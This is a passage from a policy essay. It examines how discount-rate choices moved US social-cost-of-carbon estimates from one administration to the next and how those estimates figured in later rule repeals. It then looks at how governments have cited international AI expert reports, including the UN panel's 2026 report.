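| 2.5% | $85 | $120 | $140 |
| 2.0% | $138 | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 | $380 |

The choice of discount rate can decide whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a measure cut emissions in 2020 at a cost of $150 per ton and had no other benefits. It would pass at 2.0% but fail at 2.5%, with the result changing at roughly 2.25%.

EPA based its discount rates on evidence about market interest rates. Economists can measure market rates, but using them to decide how much future people's losses count is an ethical choice. Market rates mostly reflect how living people and institutions value their own money over time, and people born in 2100 have no say in them.

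Even at the lowest discount rate, the estimates omit some kinds of climate damage, including most of the harm from extreme weather.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the figures changed with each administration:

| Period | Discount rates | Harm counted | Example per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, from 2010 | 2.5%, 3% and 5% | Worldwide | $50 at 2.5%, for 2030 emissions (2007 dollars) |
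| Trump, first term | 3% and 7% | United States only | $8 at 3% and $1 at 7%, in a 2019 rule (2016 dollars) |
| Biden, from 2021 | Earlier rates restored | Worldwide | $89 at 2.5%, for 2030 emissions (2020 dollars) |
| Biden, from 2023 | 1.5%, 2.0% and 2.5% | Worldwide | $230 at 2.0%, for 2030 emissions (2020 dollars) |
| Trump, second term | No standard estimate | United States only, unless the law requires more | Agencies should not give a money value |

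The examples are not all directly comparable, because the year of the emissions and the value of the dollar vary, but two of the Biden-era figures can be compared closely. For emissions in 2030, the estimate at a 2.5% discount rate rose from $89 to $140 when the agency updated its methods, including its climate and damage models. Lowering the rate to 2.0% then raised the estimate to $230. New research and a lower discount rate therefore both contributed substantially to the increase, though the update also changed how the discount rate varies over time.

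EPA (2024) described the change more simply, comparing its new central figure of $190 for 2020 emissions with the earlier $51. Someone who saw only those two numbers could not tell how much of the increase came from better science.

The lower estimates of the social cost of carbon from Trump's first term suited an administration that wanted fewer climate rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that they played a role in several decisions to repeal or revise earlier rules. At a constant 7% discount rate, $1,000 of harm in 100 years counts as about $1.15 today.

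The agency had a respectable reason for using 3% and 7%, which had been the government's default rates for all kinds of regulation since 2003. But the 2003 guidance recognised that harm to later generations might need different treatment, and the White House budget office had written in 2015 that 7% was unsuitable for such harm. The agency published sensitivity tests with a rate of 2.5% and with worldwide harm. Readers could see that the answer depended on those choices, but officials still used the lower estimates of harm.

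Republicans made the opposite accusation about the Biden figures. In an EPA press release, Lee Zeldin, who runs the agency under Trump, said the Biden administration had used its estimate to advance a climate agenda. Neither accusation is easy to prove from the numbers, since a government could choose a lower discount rate because it cares more about future generations or simply because it wants stricter rules. A better test is whether officials apply the same rate to long-term harms when doing so favours a policy they dislike.

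In 2025, the administration moved from changing the weight to rejecting the calculation. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies not to put a money value on emissions, even when court decisions led them to measure the amount emitted. Clark, who then headed the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, were too great and that such figures would mislead the public.

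That choice is difficult, but leaving out the number does not avoid it. If officials add up a rule's costs in dollars but put no dollar value on its climate benefits, those benefits can easily count as zero. A federal appeals court made a similar point in 2008, when it found that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". The memo would have been more persuasive if it had told agencies to publish a wide range of values and describe the uncertainty.

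The government then went much further than changing an estimate. It repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. In October it announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, according to Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026). The 2023 estimates had accompanied new standards for that industry.

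Officials said that ending the vehicle standards would save more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that this figure includes none of the standards' benefits, and that one of the agency's calculations suggested repeal could cost billions. Omitting benefits can help the case for repeal even more than discounting them heavily. The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) accuses the agency of choosing numbers that supported its decision.

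The power plant standards had health benefits as well as climate benefits. Resources for the Future estimates that the health benefits lost by repealing them are worth more than twice the agency's estimated savings. If that is right, the repeal fails a cost-benefit test even when the climate harm counts as zero. The health estimate also involves value judgements, including how much to spend to prevent a death, but an argument over the carbon discount rate alone would leave out the health benefits.

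Publishing the rates focused part of the political argument on them. This may also have made a convenient number easier to choose, because a new administration could change the published rate and the range of harm it counted without disputing most of the climate science. But a secret rate would have been just as easy to change, and critics would have found the change harder to notice. Not every change after an election is an abuse, because if elected governments should supply the weights, as Schroeder's argument allows, voters can choose a government that gives future harm less importance.

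### The missing comparison

We can't know from these cases what the government would have done if the weights had stayed secret. The closest comparison is between the nuclear waste committee, CoRWM, and the attempts that failed before it. However, CoRWM notes that the political climate had improved by the late 1990s, as memories of major accidents faded and nuclear power declined. The committee also consulted the public throughout and proposed that only willing communities should host a site. Any of these changes might explain why its recommendations did better than earlier ones.

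The other cases have similar problems. British ministers had already fallen out with Nutt before the 2010 ranking, and might have ignored it whether or not its weights were disclosed. American administrations with opposite climate policies would probably have changed the social cost of carbon even if the discount rate had been secret. The cases also came to attention partly because the weights were published, so they cannot show how often officials use convenient weights when nobody can see them.

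The nuclear and carbon cases apply only in part to AI. The nuclear committee advised a single government on a defined set of options, whereas the international AI panels inform many governments that are considering different policies. The carbon case is a closer parallel for the treatment of future catastrophes. If an AI panel published how much weight it gives deaths in 2100 relative to deaths today, governments that wanted stricter or looser rules would probably argue about that number. A panel could prepare for this by publishing the result at several discount rates from the start, though American agencies did the same and still had a bitter dispute.

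### How governments have used the two AI reports

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report do not publish weights, so governments' reactions to them cannot show how governments would use published weights. The reactions do show how governments refer to expert assessments of AI. A government that mentions or summarises a report has cited it, but the report has influence only if it leads the government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

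The Australian government cites the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues on a web page that summarises it and names the Australian expert on the advisory panel and several Australian organisations that contributed. According to the page, the findings highlight the need for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks. The page does not connect the report to any Australian law, budget or programme, though officials may have used the report elsewhere.

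At the launch of the UN panel's report on 1 July 2026, António Guterres told governments, "do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The panel's co-chairs then declined to recommend anything. When a reporter asked why they had not proposed an international body to test AI models before release, Ressa replied that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". She argued that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

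Guterres's advice rested on a judgement as well as the evidence, since a government could accept every finding and still respond to the evidence dilemma by waiting. The secretary-general was entitled to make that judgement, but news coverage can easily confuse it with the panel's work. UN News' *'The science is here'* reports his call for action alongside the panel's warnings, and many readers will probably take them as one message.

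Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' transcript of a session on safe and trustworthy AI, gives some idea of how they used it. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, one of the co-chairs, said that 170 countries were present. She said that the panel provides evidence and the dialogue direction.

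Her fellow co-chair, from Costa Rica, cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. She used this to argue for what she called minimal viable interoperability. Before the next dialogue in 2027, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in more languages.

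Costa Rica used the finding as a reason for a specific policy, but that doesn't show that the report influenced it. The report was less than a week old, and Costa Rica may well have wanted such a system before reading it. The proposal would also bring back the problem of weights, because countries could agree on what to call a privacy breach or a cyberattack and still disagree about whether the two belong in the same risk class.

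Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, also cited the panel, saying it had emphasised a shift from overseeing fixed AI models to governing systems whose behaviour changes over time. He added that the UN's own governance laboratory in Valencia had found evidence of the same shift, so his support for more adaptive rules did not depend on the panel alone.

A Japanese official at the same session made a much stronger claim about the OECD's AI principles, saying that Japan had based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on them. This is a government's own account, and researchers could check it by comparing the texts. However, because the principles tell governments what to aim for, their influence is easier to see in a law than that of a panel that makes no recommendations, even if the panel's evidence persuaded ministers that they needed the law.

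The fate of the drug ranking suggests that governments can set aside almost any finding, although Gill told UN News that the inequalities described in the panel's report were now on the record and "impossible to set aside". To find out whether governments do set them aside, researchers could compare what governments had proposed before 1 July 2026 with what they bring to the 2027 dialogue. A new proposal that uses the panel's evidence would suggest that the report had influenced governments, especially if officials could produce earlier drafts and explain what changed their minds.
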